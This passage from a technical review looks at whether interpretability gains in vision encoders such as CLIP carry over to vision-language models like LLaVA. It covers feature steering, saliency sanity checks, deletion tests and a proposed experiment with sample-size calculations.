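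In one layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features were steerable at a cutoff of 0.1, and about 100 of them moved nearly all the probability to a single concept. A similar share of CLIP's own neurons were steerable, but there are far fewer of them. A sampled quarter of the neurons could steer toward about 50 of 5,000 concepts, compared with about 550 for a quarter of the features.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 19% for LLaVA. Joseph and colleagues' score ignores the feature's name, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass easily. The score also can't show whether a feature that steers CLIP would still steer a language model connected to CLIP through a projector.

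### Reading a concept and writing it

An SAE has two vectors for each feature. Its encoder multiplies the token by one vector to compute how active the feature is, and people name the feature from these activations. Its decoder adds the other vector, $d_k$, when it rebuilds the token, and steering uses only $d_k$. The SAE's training fits both vectors to reconstruct the token, but it does not require LLaVA to respond to $d_k$.

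How much LLaVA responds depends on $u_i$, the part of the answer's gradient that the projector and the language model supply for patch token $i$. For a small edit of size $c$, the score changes by approximately

$$c \sum_i u_i \cdot d_k.$$

Suppose there is one token with two numbers, and the gradient of the score is $u = (3, 4)$. Editing along a feature with $d_k = (1, 0)$ changes the score by 3 per unit, while editing along one with $d_k = (0.8, -0.6)$ doesn't change it, even if the feature is accurately named. The unit direction that changes the score most is $(0.6, 0.8)$, parallel to the gradient, which changes it by 5 per unit.

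de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, turned this into a steering method. For a question such as which word best describes an object's colour, they compute how the language model's output changes with the visual tokens and average this over a few images. The result gives a steering direction for any single-word answer. To change yellow into pink, they add the direction that most raises "pink" relative to "yellow" to the tokens covering the object.

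They tested the method on Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer vision-language model, and compared it with two other methods. One is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples. The other, Emb-Lens, compares visual tokens with the language model's input word vectors, much as Fan and colleagues did to name tokens. In the reading test, each method had to pick the right concept out of four. In the steering test, its edit had to make the model give the target answer. All the edits were equally strong, and the classifier and the new method each used 16 images per concept.

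| Method | Reading object names | Steering object names | Reading colours | Steering colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emb-Lens | 61.4% | 4.7% | 51.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained classifier | 86.8% | 9.7% | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 78.7% | 43.8% | 72.5% | 83.5% |

The trained classifier was the best at reading object names, but its directions rarely changed the model's answer. A direction that identifies a concept well can therefore be poor at changing the language model's answers about it. Decoder-as-a-Probe also had fewer side effects. When de Senneville and colleagues adjusted the methods to flip yes-or-no attributes equally often, Decoder-as-a-Probe's edits changed the object's name in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained classifier.

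The main comparison doesn't include SAE features, so it doesn't show how far they fall short of the best direction. But it suggests why an encoder can't guarantee steerability by itself. The gradient depends on the question and the language model, so the same encoder feature could steer one LVLM well and hardly affect another.

### Removing weak features and adding named ones

Kulkarni and colleagues tried to improve both interpretability and steerability with a "concept bottleneck SAE". They kept the 30,000 original features with the highest sum of the two scores, then added features for concepts that the user wants but the SAE lacks. The original SAE had a feature for 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in the first list, but for only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only one name, so some of the missing words may have been a feature's second-best match.

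Three training objectives shape the added features, while the weights of the kept features stay fixed:

- The kept and added features together should reproduce the original token.
- Each added feature should be active when CLIP's zero-shot classifier finds the concept in the image.
- The concept should still be readable from the reconstructed token.

The table gives average scores for LLaVA-1.5.

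| Features | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Removed | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| New SAE (kept and added) | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Average steerability rose by 23%, but all of this came from removing weak features, not from making the others steer better. The kept features alone average 0.252, slightly more than the new SAE as a whole. The method selected them partly for their steerability, so their average almost had to rise.

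The added features have the best names but steer less well than the kept ones. Steering with one named "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer". A likely reason is that the objective meant to make them steerable measures only whether the SAE's own concept encoder can detect the concept again. LLaVA's language model isn't used in the training, so the added features aren't optimized to affect its answers. They still steer better on average than the original SAE's features, which is useful to someone who needs a concept the SAE didn't find.

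### Features from inside the language model

SAEs can also decompose visual tokens after the projector. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one on the visual tokens in layer 8 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named each feature based on the image regions that activated it most, and Yan and colleagues sorted the features by name into 64 groups, such as people or clothing. For each question, a small trained network picks the relevant groups and finds the patches where they are most active. Other small trained modules add the content of those features back to these patches' tokens. At a later layer, the method also weakens the directions that dominate the visual tokens.

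The model's score on CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, rose from 78.5 to 81.6, mostly because accuracy on distance questions rose from 76.2% to 85.7%. Yan and colleagues also tested whether the grouping mattered. Without the later weakening step, the model scored 80.9 with the named groups and 78.6 with random ones. The named groups therefore improved the answers, which is stronger evidence of their influence than a picture of the patches that activate a feature.

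However, the method didn't help on every task or model. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, accuracy rose by 12.1 points on spatial relations but fell by 8.3 on counting. On medical images, the method lowered Qwen's accuracy from 65.30% to 63.10%. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to the SAE's training on everyday photographs, which gave it few medical concepts. The vision encoder stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides more evidence about the language model's visual features than about whether a better encoder would help.

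### Building sparsity into CLIP

None of these SAEs changes the encoder. They show that some directions in ordinary CLIP or in a language model can be named and used for steering, but not what would happen if someone made the encoder itself more interpretable. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing that in *Sparse CLIP*, where they trained a CLIP model from scratch to produce sparse, nameable features and then built a vision-language model on it.

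The modified encoder differs from CLIP in its final projection, which adds a ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero and outputs 55,296 numbers instead of 768. The training was otherwise much the same and included no separate penalty for active features.

This produces sparsity partly because CLIP's training lowers the similarity between an image and captions for other images. If the image and caption vectors can't contain negative numbers, their cosine similarity is zero only when they share no active features. For example, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$ have a similarity of zero, but $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$ don't. Unrelated images and captions therefore need different active features, and a longer vector makes more features available. In small trials, adding only the ReLU reduced accuracy, and lengthening the vector without it left every feature active.

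Qin and colleagues trained two large versions on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs. Sparse+ is sparser because it has a lower limit on a factor that multiplies the similarities during training. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | Dense CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active at once | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six general classification sets, including ImageNet | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
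| Average of six fine-grained classification sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |

Sparse+ uses only about 260 of its 55,296 features for a typical input. It classifies images about as well as the dense model but is clearly worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse models focus on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several things. The longer projection adds 14% more weights to the image encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity on accuracy.

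Clarity measures interpretability as the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, averaged over the active features. Unlike the monosemanticity score, it counts weak and strong activations equally. On ImageNet, Sparse scored 0.549 and Sparse+ 0.559, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two published CLIP SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset itself. On a sample of web images, Sparse+ scored 0.557 and the SAEs 0.509 and 0.450. At least one of these SAEs came from a smaller CLIP model, so differences between the encoders may explain part of the gap. An SAE trained on the matching dense model would have been a fairer comparison.

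Another advantage of Sparse CLIP over most vision SAEs is that the same features are active for images and text. Qin and colleagues could therefore name a feature by finding the words that activate it most. One feature responds to both the words "David Beckham" and pictures of him. Earlier in training, it had represented goatees and then the actor Ryan Gosling, so a name applies only to a particular version of the encoder.

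### A vision-language model built on sparse features

Qin and colleagues connected Sparse+ to Llama 3.1 8B through a two-layer projector. They first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the language model on 2.5 million images with questions and answers. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

They also built models on the dense CLIP and on the less sparse version and compared all three on four question-answering benchmarks.

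| Benchmark | Dense CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 39.6 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 |
| TextVQA (reading text) | 48.9 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| POPE (which objects are present) | 80.8 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

The model did about as well with either sparse encoder as with the dense one, or slightly better. FARE, by contrast, lowered LLaVA's POPE score by about eight points. But Qin and colleagues trained new parts around the sparse encoder. They also don't report repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

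They tested steering on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, asking the Sparse+ model for the main subject of each. The procedure went like this:

1. Give the image's correct label to CLIP's text encoder, find the features it activates most, and set them to zero in the image's features.
2. Pick another ImageNet label at random, find its most active features in the same way, and raise them to a chosen strength.
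3. Pass the edited features to the projector, and measure how similar the model's answer is in meaning to each label.

For a photograph of a goldfish, this might mean removing the goldfish features and adding tractor features. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. Changing only one or two features at a strength of 2.0 worked well, but with more features at high strengths, the model increasingly gave abnormally long, broken answers.

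The test doesn't show how well removing a concept works by itself, because Qin and colleagues removed one concept and added another for every image. Raising the new concept's features more strongly moved the answers further from the correct label, so the added concept must have caused part of that shift. In separate examples, they made the model leave out a sensitive word such as "password" by suppressing its features, but they give no overall success rate for suppression alone.

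We also don't know how much of the image the sparse features describe inside this model. CLIP's training applies the new projection to the class token, but the paper doesn't specify whether the language model receives that token, the patch tokens or both. If it receives patch tokens, their features could be harder to name than the ones Qin and colleagues measured.

The steering test has no dense baseline either. Pach and colleagues could steer LLaVA with features of its original encoder, so concept directions from an ordinary CLIP might have steered a similarly trained model just as well. Sparse CLIP shows that an LVLM can work with a more interpretable encoder and be steered with its named features, but not that the new encoder made the model easier to steer.

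## What evidence would show that interpretability has transferred?

A heat map can become sharper without any change to the model behind it. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple map that scores each visual token by how strongly its final vector points towards a given word. On Qwen2-VL-2B, these maps had an average overlap of 21.23% with the named object. Applying a filter to the map to smooth away isolated bright spots raised this to 24.82%, and also subtracting from the map the activity that belongs to earlier words in the answer raised it to 27.37%.

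When swapping the encoder makes LLaVA's maps sharper, the sharpness alone is weak evidence of how LLaVA reaches its answers. Better evidence comes from changing the model or the image and seeing what happens to the map or the answer.

### Randomising part of the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. The test replaces the trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. If a map stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned. An edge detector's output would stay the same, for example, because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using the network. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map.

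To test whether an attribution map depends on a model's weights, researchers randomise all the weights at once, randomise them cumulatively layer by layer, or randomise one layer while leaving the others unchanged. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation is one method whose maps did not depend on the model's weights.

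The test also works on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier called HiT and found little similarity between the classifier's maps before and after randomisation.

In LLaVA, randomising only the language model would show how much of Gong and colleagues' combined map comes from the encoder. The trained and randomised models would have to receive the same answer text, because a random language model produces nonsense. In the earlier example with a dog and a beach, the four patches had heat values of 0.56, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.16 in the combined map with the fine-tuned encoder. If a randomised language model spread its attention evenly, the values would be 0.60, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15. The map would barely change, and the dog's share of the heat would rise from 0.66 to 0.70. Gong and colleagues don't report this test, although it needs no training and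 would take little time.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, and the result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to predict the shape and another to predict the digit. On these tasks, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random network's maps, and guided backpropagation passed the test.

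Images like these would suit an LVLM well because the question can specify which object to look at. If someone asks LLaVA for the digit and then for the shape, the highlighted region of the heatmap should move from the digit to the shape. The encoder alone can't cause this shift because it doesn't receive the question.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test hides the regions of an image one by one, starting with the hottest, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. The score is the average of these probabilities, and lower is better. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the hottest regions first, so a higher score is better.

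Suppose an LVLM gives "racket" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a tennis player, mostly because of the court and the net.

| Order of deletion | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket, crowd, court, net | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Court, net, racket, crowd | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The first map wins the pointing game and loses the deletion test.

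Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, ran both kinds of test on several LVLMs. They also introduced a method called EAGLE, which builds its map out of deletions and insertions:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar colour, for example 64 of them.
2. Try adding each remaining region to the set of chosen ones. Compute the answer's probability with only the chosen regions visible, $p_{\text{only}}$, and with only those regions hidden, $p_{\text{hidden}}$.
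3. Keep the region that gives the highest $p_{\text{only}} + (1 - p_{\text{hidden}})$.
4. Repeat until every region has a rank.

The table shows their results for words that name objects in captions. LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++ use gradients, and TAM is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Map | Hottest point on the object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 11.7% | 0.406 | 0.404 |
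| LLaVA-1.5-7B | iGOS++ | 55.8% | 0.409 | 0.381 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TAM | 14.3% | 0.386 | 0.416 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EAGLE | 77.9% | 0.640 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | iGOS++ | 59.6% | 0.482 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TAM | 40.6% | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EAGLE | 73.8% | 0.811 | 0.213 |

On LLaVA, iGOS++ hits the object in the pointing game almost five times as often as LLaVA-CAM, but their scores are nearly the same on insertion and similar on deletion, the two tests of what the answer depends on. On Qwen, iGOS++ hits the object more often than TAM, but TAM does better on both tests. A higher pointing-game score can therefore come with similar or lower faithfulness.

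EAGLE leads on insertion and deletion partly because it chooses regions by almost the same quantities that those metrics measure. Its pointing-game score is fairer evidence, since its search doesn't use object masks. All the LLaVA localisation scores are multiples of 1/77, so the test probably covered only 77 words. Even so, the gap between 9 hits and 60 is far too large to be chance.

That score also affects how to interpret the 5.56% for LLaVA's attention maps. Chen and colleagues used LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, and the hottest region was usually on the right object. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the images and words were different. Still, LLaVA's answers seem to have depended on sensible parts of the image all along, and much of the mess in its attention maps probably comes from the maps themselves rather than from the model. Grad-ECLIP suggests the same about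 CLIP alone.

### Do deletion tests work on generated text?

Li and colleagues reject these tests for LVLMs. A classifier always gives a probability for "cat", but an LVLM may write a different sentence when part of the image is hidden, and that sentence may not include the word "cat". The tests also need many runs for every word. They therefore score plausibility, or how well a map matches the objects people would point to, and infer that a model with better maps is more explainable.

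Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of changing sentences by keeping the original answer fixed. For "A cat is perched on a banana tree", they give the model the altered image and the word "A", then record the probability it assigns to "cat", even if it would have written something else.

But the earlier words can then make the later ones predictable. For example, "banana tree" makes "bananas" likely later in the answer even with no image. A test that counts every word would therefore mostly measure how predictable English is. Chen and colleagues partly deal with this by also scoring only the sensitive words, meaning those whose probability changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is hidden. On visual questions, LLaVA's deletion scores across three methods ranged only from 0.747 to 0.775 for whole answers, but from 0.503 to 0.604 for sensitive words.

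The objection about computing time is stronger, since EAGLE needed 283 seconds to explain one word from LLaVA, compared with 1.7 seconds for TAM. Hiding regions also makes an image unusual, so an answer may change because the model was not trained on images with grey blotches. One control is to hide random regions of the same total size and count only the extra effect of hiding the highlighted ones.

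Deleting parts of an image can also test explanations of a model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues took LVLMs' wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about objects and looked for the smallest part of the image whose removal corrected each answer. LLaVA reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and their method traced the error to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork and recognised it once they removed the head of the fork. The black bag in Gong and colleagues' bedroom photograph needs this kind of check. However, a search over many ways of hiding regions may find one that flips the answer by accident, especially when the model was already unsure.

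### Attention as an explanation

The case for attention maps is that attention is part of the model's computation, whereas a gradient map is calculated separately afterwards. Attention is also the only way image content can reach the words.

However, a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little to the output, as the visual sinks do. Chen and colleagues similarly object that activation maps reflect what one layer responds to and have no direct causal link to the answer. Raw attention maps also look unconvincing. In Li and colleagues' test on Qwen2-VL-2B, they overlapped with objects by 8.2%, compared with 21.23% for the simple map the researchers started from.

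Researchers can reasonably use attention to suggest where content came from and interventions to test whether it mattered. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do this for Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They replace each feed-forward network in the language model with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the original's output using features people may be able to name. They then trace how these features activate one another as the model produces an answer. Because the features on visual tokens are hard to interpret, they combine attention over the encoder's last layers into maps that suggest which part of the image each token describes.

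To test a traced circuit, they change its features, or transplant part of it into a similar circuit, and see whether the output changes as expected. They judge the results by inspection rather than with a score, and run the tests on the model with transcoders, which only approximates Gemma. Still, unlike heat maps, the method could show whether a clearer encoder feature activates the right features in the language model, or whether the model produces its answer another way.

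### What the user study measured

User studies of explanations provide another kind of evidence. The main result of Gong and colleagues' study was that people's accuracy rose from 40% to 65% in the cases CLIP got wrong.

Twenty people took part, but the 20 cases were split four ways, so each percentage comes from five photographs. If everyone misjudged one photograph, replacing it with one that everyone judged correctly would raise the score by 20 points. The photographs probably also differed between the two encoders, since each set had to include five that the encoder classified correctly and five that it didn't.

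Twenty answers about the same photograph give less information than 20 independent ones. If their correlation is 0.2, they give only as much as $20/(1 + 19\times0.2) \approx 4$ independent answers. Each percentage is then based on the equivalent of about 21 independent answers, and the difference between 40% and 65% wouldn't quite be significant at the 5% level. The real correlation could be lower or higher, and Gong and colleagues report only how much people's scores varied.

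They suggest that people mentally clean up a noisy map by keeping its largest connected area, which works only when that area is the object. This fits their observation that people often chose the sparsest map. If the true class tends to have the sparsest map, sparsity is a useful clue, and fine-tuning makes it easier to see. But someone can pick the sparsest map without understanding anything about CLIP, and would be just as confident when that choice was wrong.

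Filtering the original encoder's maps until they are as sparse as the fine-tuned encoder's could separate these readings. If people then do equally well with both sets of maps, the benefit came from how the maps look.

The task also rewarded people for finding the true class, not for predicting CLIP's choice. A study of LLaVA should instead test whether people can predict what LLaVA will do.

### Four encoders and three ways of joining them

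Fine-tuning changes several things at once, so a decisive experiment would need to do more than compare LLaVA using its original encoder with LLaVA using the fine-tuned one.

| Encoder | Further training | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | Starting point |
| Control | Same images, noise and number of updates, but no attacks | Effect of more training on ImageNet |
| FARE | Attacks with a per-pixel limit, aimed at robustness | Effect of adversarial training in general |
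| Adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) | Gong and colleagues' loss | Effect of their penalty |

The control is the most important addition. It uses the AFT loss with $\delta = 0$, so the encoder only learns to give its old output for a slightly noisy image. If LLaVA's maps improve as much with the control as with AFT, the attacks did not cause the improvement. Gong and colleagues needed 94 hours on four graphics cards to fine-tune ViT-L/14, mostly because each update includes ten attack steps. The control omits those steps, so it should take roughly a tenth as long.

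Researchers should train all three modified encoders on 336-by-336-pixel images, so that every version of LLaVA has the same 24-by-24 grid. They would then join the original encoder and each modified one to LLaVA in the three ways already described: swapping it in without retraining, freezing it and retraining the other parts, and training it jointly with them. This gives 12 kinds of model. The eight that need retraining should each have at least three runs, because two runs that start from the same encoder can produce different projectors.

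The swap should come first because it needs no further training of LLaVA. If AFT helps after a swap but not after LLaVA is retrained with the encoder frozen, the language model has probably learned to rely on other features. If AFT helps with a frozen encoder but not after joint training, the training has probably changed the encoder itself.

### What to measure

The first outcome is the language model's attention without the encoder's. Researchers should measure it in the middle layers and give each model the same answer text. They should report the object's share of all attention and its share of the attention to the image. They should also report the map that combines the language model's attention with the encoder's, to show how much adding the encoder's attention makes the results look better.

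Deletion tests come next, with a correction for robustness. An adversarially trained encoder may react less to any missing region, which would make its raw results misleading. Suppose hiding the highlighted regions and hiding random ones lower the probability of the answer by these amounts:

| Encoder | Highlighted regions | Random regions | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
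| AFT | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The raw drop makes the AFT map look worse, but both maps pick out important regions equally well. The random regions should match the highlighted ones in number and size. Hiding each region separately and correlating the effect with the region's heat would also help, because the result would then depend on the whole map instead of its brightest part.

For the unit claim, researchers should measure alignment in layer 23, which LLaVA reads, and again after the projector. Because the projector can rotate named directions, they should test SAE features as well as single neurons. They should train a separate SAE for each encoder at both places and make all the SAEs the same size. The names should come from a different model than the one under study. Kulkarni and colleagues partly did this by training their added features with one CLIP model's labels and scoring all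 features with another's.

Steering then tests whether the named features affect answers. Kulkarni and colleagues set one feature to 50 and left the others either at zero or at their values for a white image. Both versions test whether a feature can make the model produce a word. To test whether the model needs the feature, researchers should also set it to zero for photographs that contain the concept. Kulkarni and colleagues counted a score as high if it was above the average for the same SAE, but a comparison between encoders should use the same fixed cutoff for all of them. Otherwise, if all of an encoder's features improved equally, the average would rise too and the encoder would appear not to have improved.

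Measuring task accuracy shows how much performance is lost for each gain in interpretability. The tests should cover reading text and locating objects as well as naming them, because encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet can lose the ability to represent writing.

The last outcome is whether people can predict LLaVA's errors. Participants would see a photograph and a question, but not LLaVA's answer, and would judge whether the answer was right. One group would also see the original encoder's map, another the AFT encoder's map, and a third the original encoder's map filtered to the same sparsity as the AFT encoder's. A fourth group would see no map. All groups should judge the same questions, chosen so that LLaVA answers half of them correctly with both encoders and the other half incorrectly with both.

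### What the results would mean

| Claim | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | With AFT, the language model's own attention favours the object more than with the control | Only the combined map improves, or the control does equally well |
| Unit | More units have accurate names in layer 23 and after the projector | The gain in layer 23 disappears after the projector, for neurons and SAE features alike |
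| Faithfulness | Hiding highlighted regions has a larger extra effect, and removing named features more often removes their concepts from answers | Maps or names improve, but these effects don't |

FARE decides what deserves the credit. If it does as well as AFT, interpretability has still transferred, but the special penalty wasn't needed.

The human test measures usefulness, so its results can differ from those of the other tests. Faithful maps may be too complicated to help people predict errors, and people may predict errors better with AFT maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If they predict errors no better with AFT maps than with the filtered maps, there is no evidence that the encoder helped them beyond making the maps tidier.

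A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute a claim, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, for example two percentage points, and reject a claim only if the whole confidence interval lies below it.

### How many images it would take

Suppose LLaVA's pointing-game scores on the 144 images, 5.56% with the original encoder and 7.64% with AFT, were the true rates. The number of images needed for each encoder would then be approximately

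$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $p_1 = 0.0556$ and $p_2 = 0.0764$, the numerator is $7.85 \times 0.123 \approx 0.966$ and the denominator is about 0.000433. The result is about 2,230 images per encoder, or 4,460 in total if each encoder gets its own set. With 144 images per encoder, the same test would detect the difference about 11% of the time.

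Testing both encoders on the same images is better. Images that both hit or both miss then say nothing about which is better, and only the disagreements count. Let $b$ be the share of images that only the new encoder hits and $c$ the share that only the original hits. The difference $d = b - c$ is still 2.08 points, and the number of images needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

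| Disagreement between the encoders | $b + c$ | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| The new encoder hits everything the original hits | 2.08% | About 375 |
| Some hits in each direction | 6% | About 1,090 |
| The hits are unrelated | 12.35% | About 2,240 |

If the two encoders' hits are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of images needed per encoder, but both can be tested on the same set, which halves the total. Gong and colleagues used the same images for both encoders, so the paired figures apply. They don't report $b$ and $c$, but even the best case requires more than twice their 144 images.

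Finding enough images is easy. Gong and colleagues had 12,419 ImageNet photographs with masks and used so few because they restricted LLaVA to ten classes. If researchers tested one main outcome for each of the three claims and divided the 5% significance level by three to account for the multiple tests, the number of images needed would rise from 2,230 to about 3,000, still far fewer than the number available.

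Computing time is a tighter limit. At 283 seconds per word, running EAGLE on 2,230 images would take about 175 hours for each model. With 64 regions, EAGLE tests 2,080 sets of regions per word. Hiding each of the 64 regions once instead would take about 5 hours at the same speed.

In the human study, telling 50% accuracy from 60% takes about 385 independent answers per group. If 20 people judge each photograph and their answers have the same assumed correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 1,850 answers, or 93 photographs instead of five. Using more photographs with fewer judges each would reduce the number of answers needed, because another answer about the same photograph adds less information than an answer about a new one.
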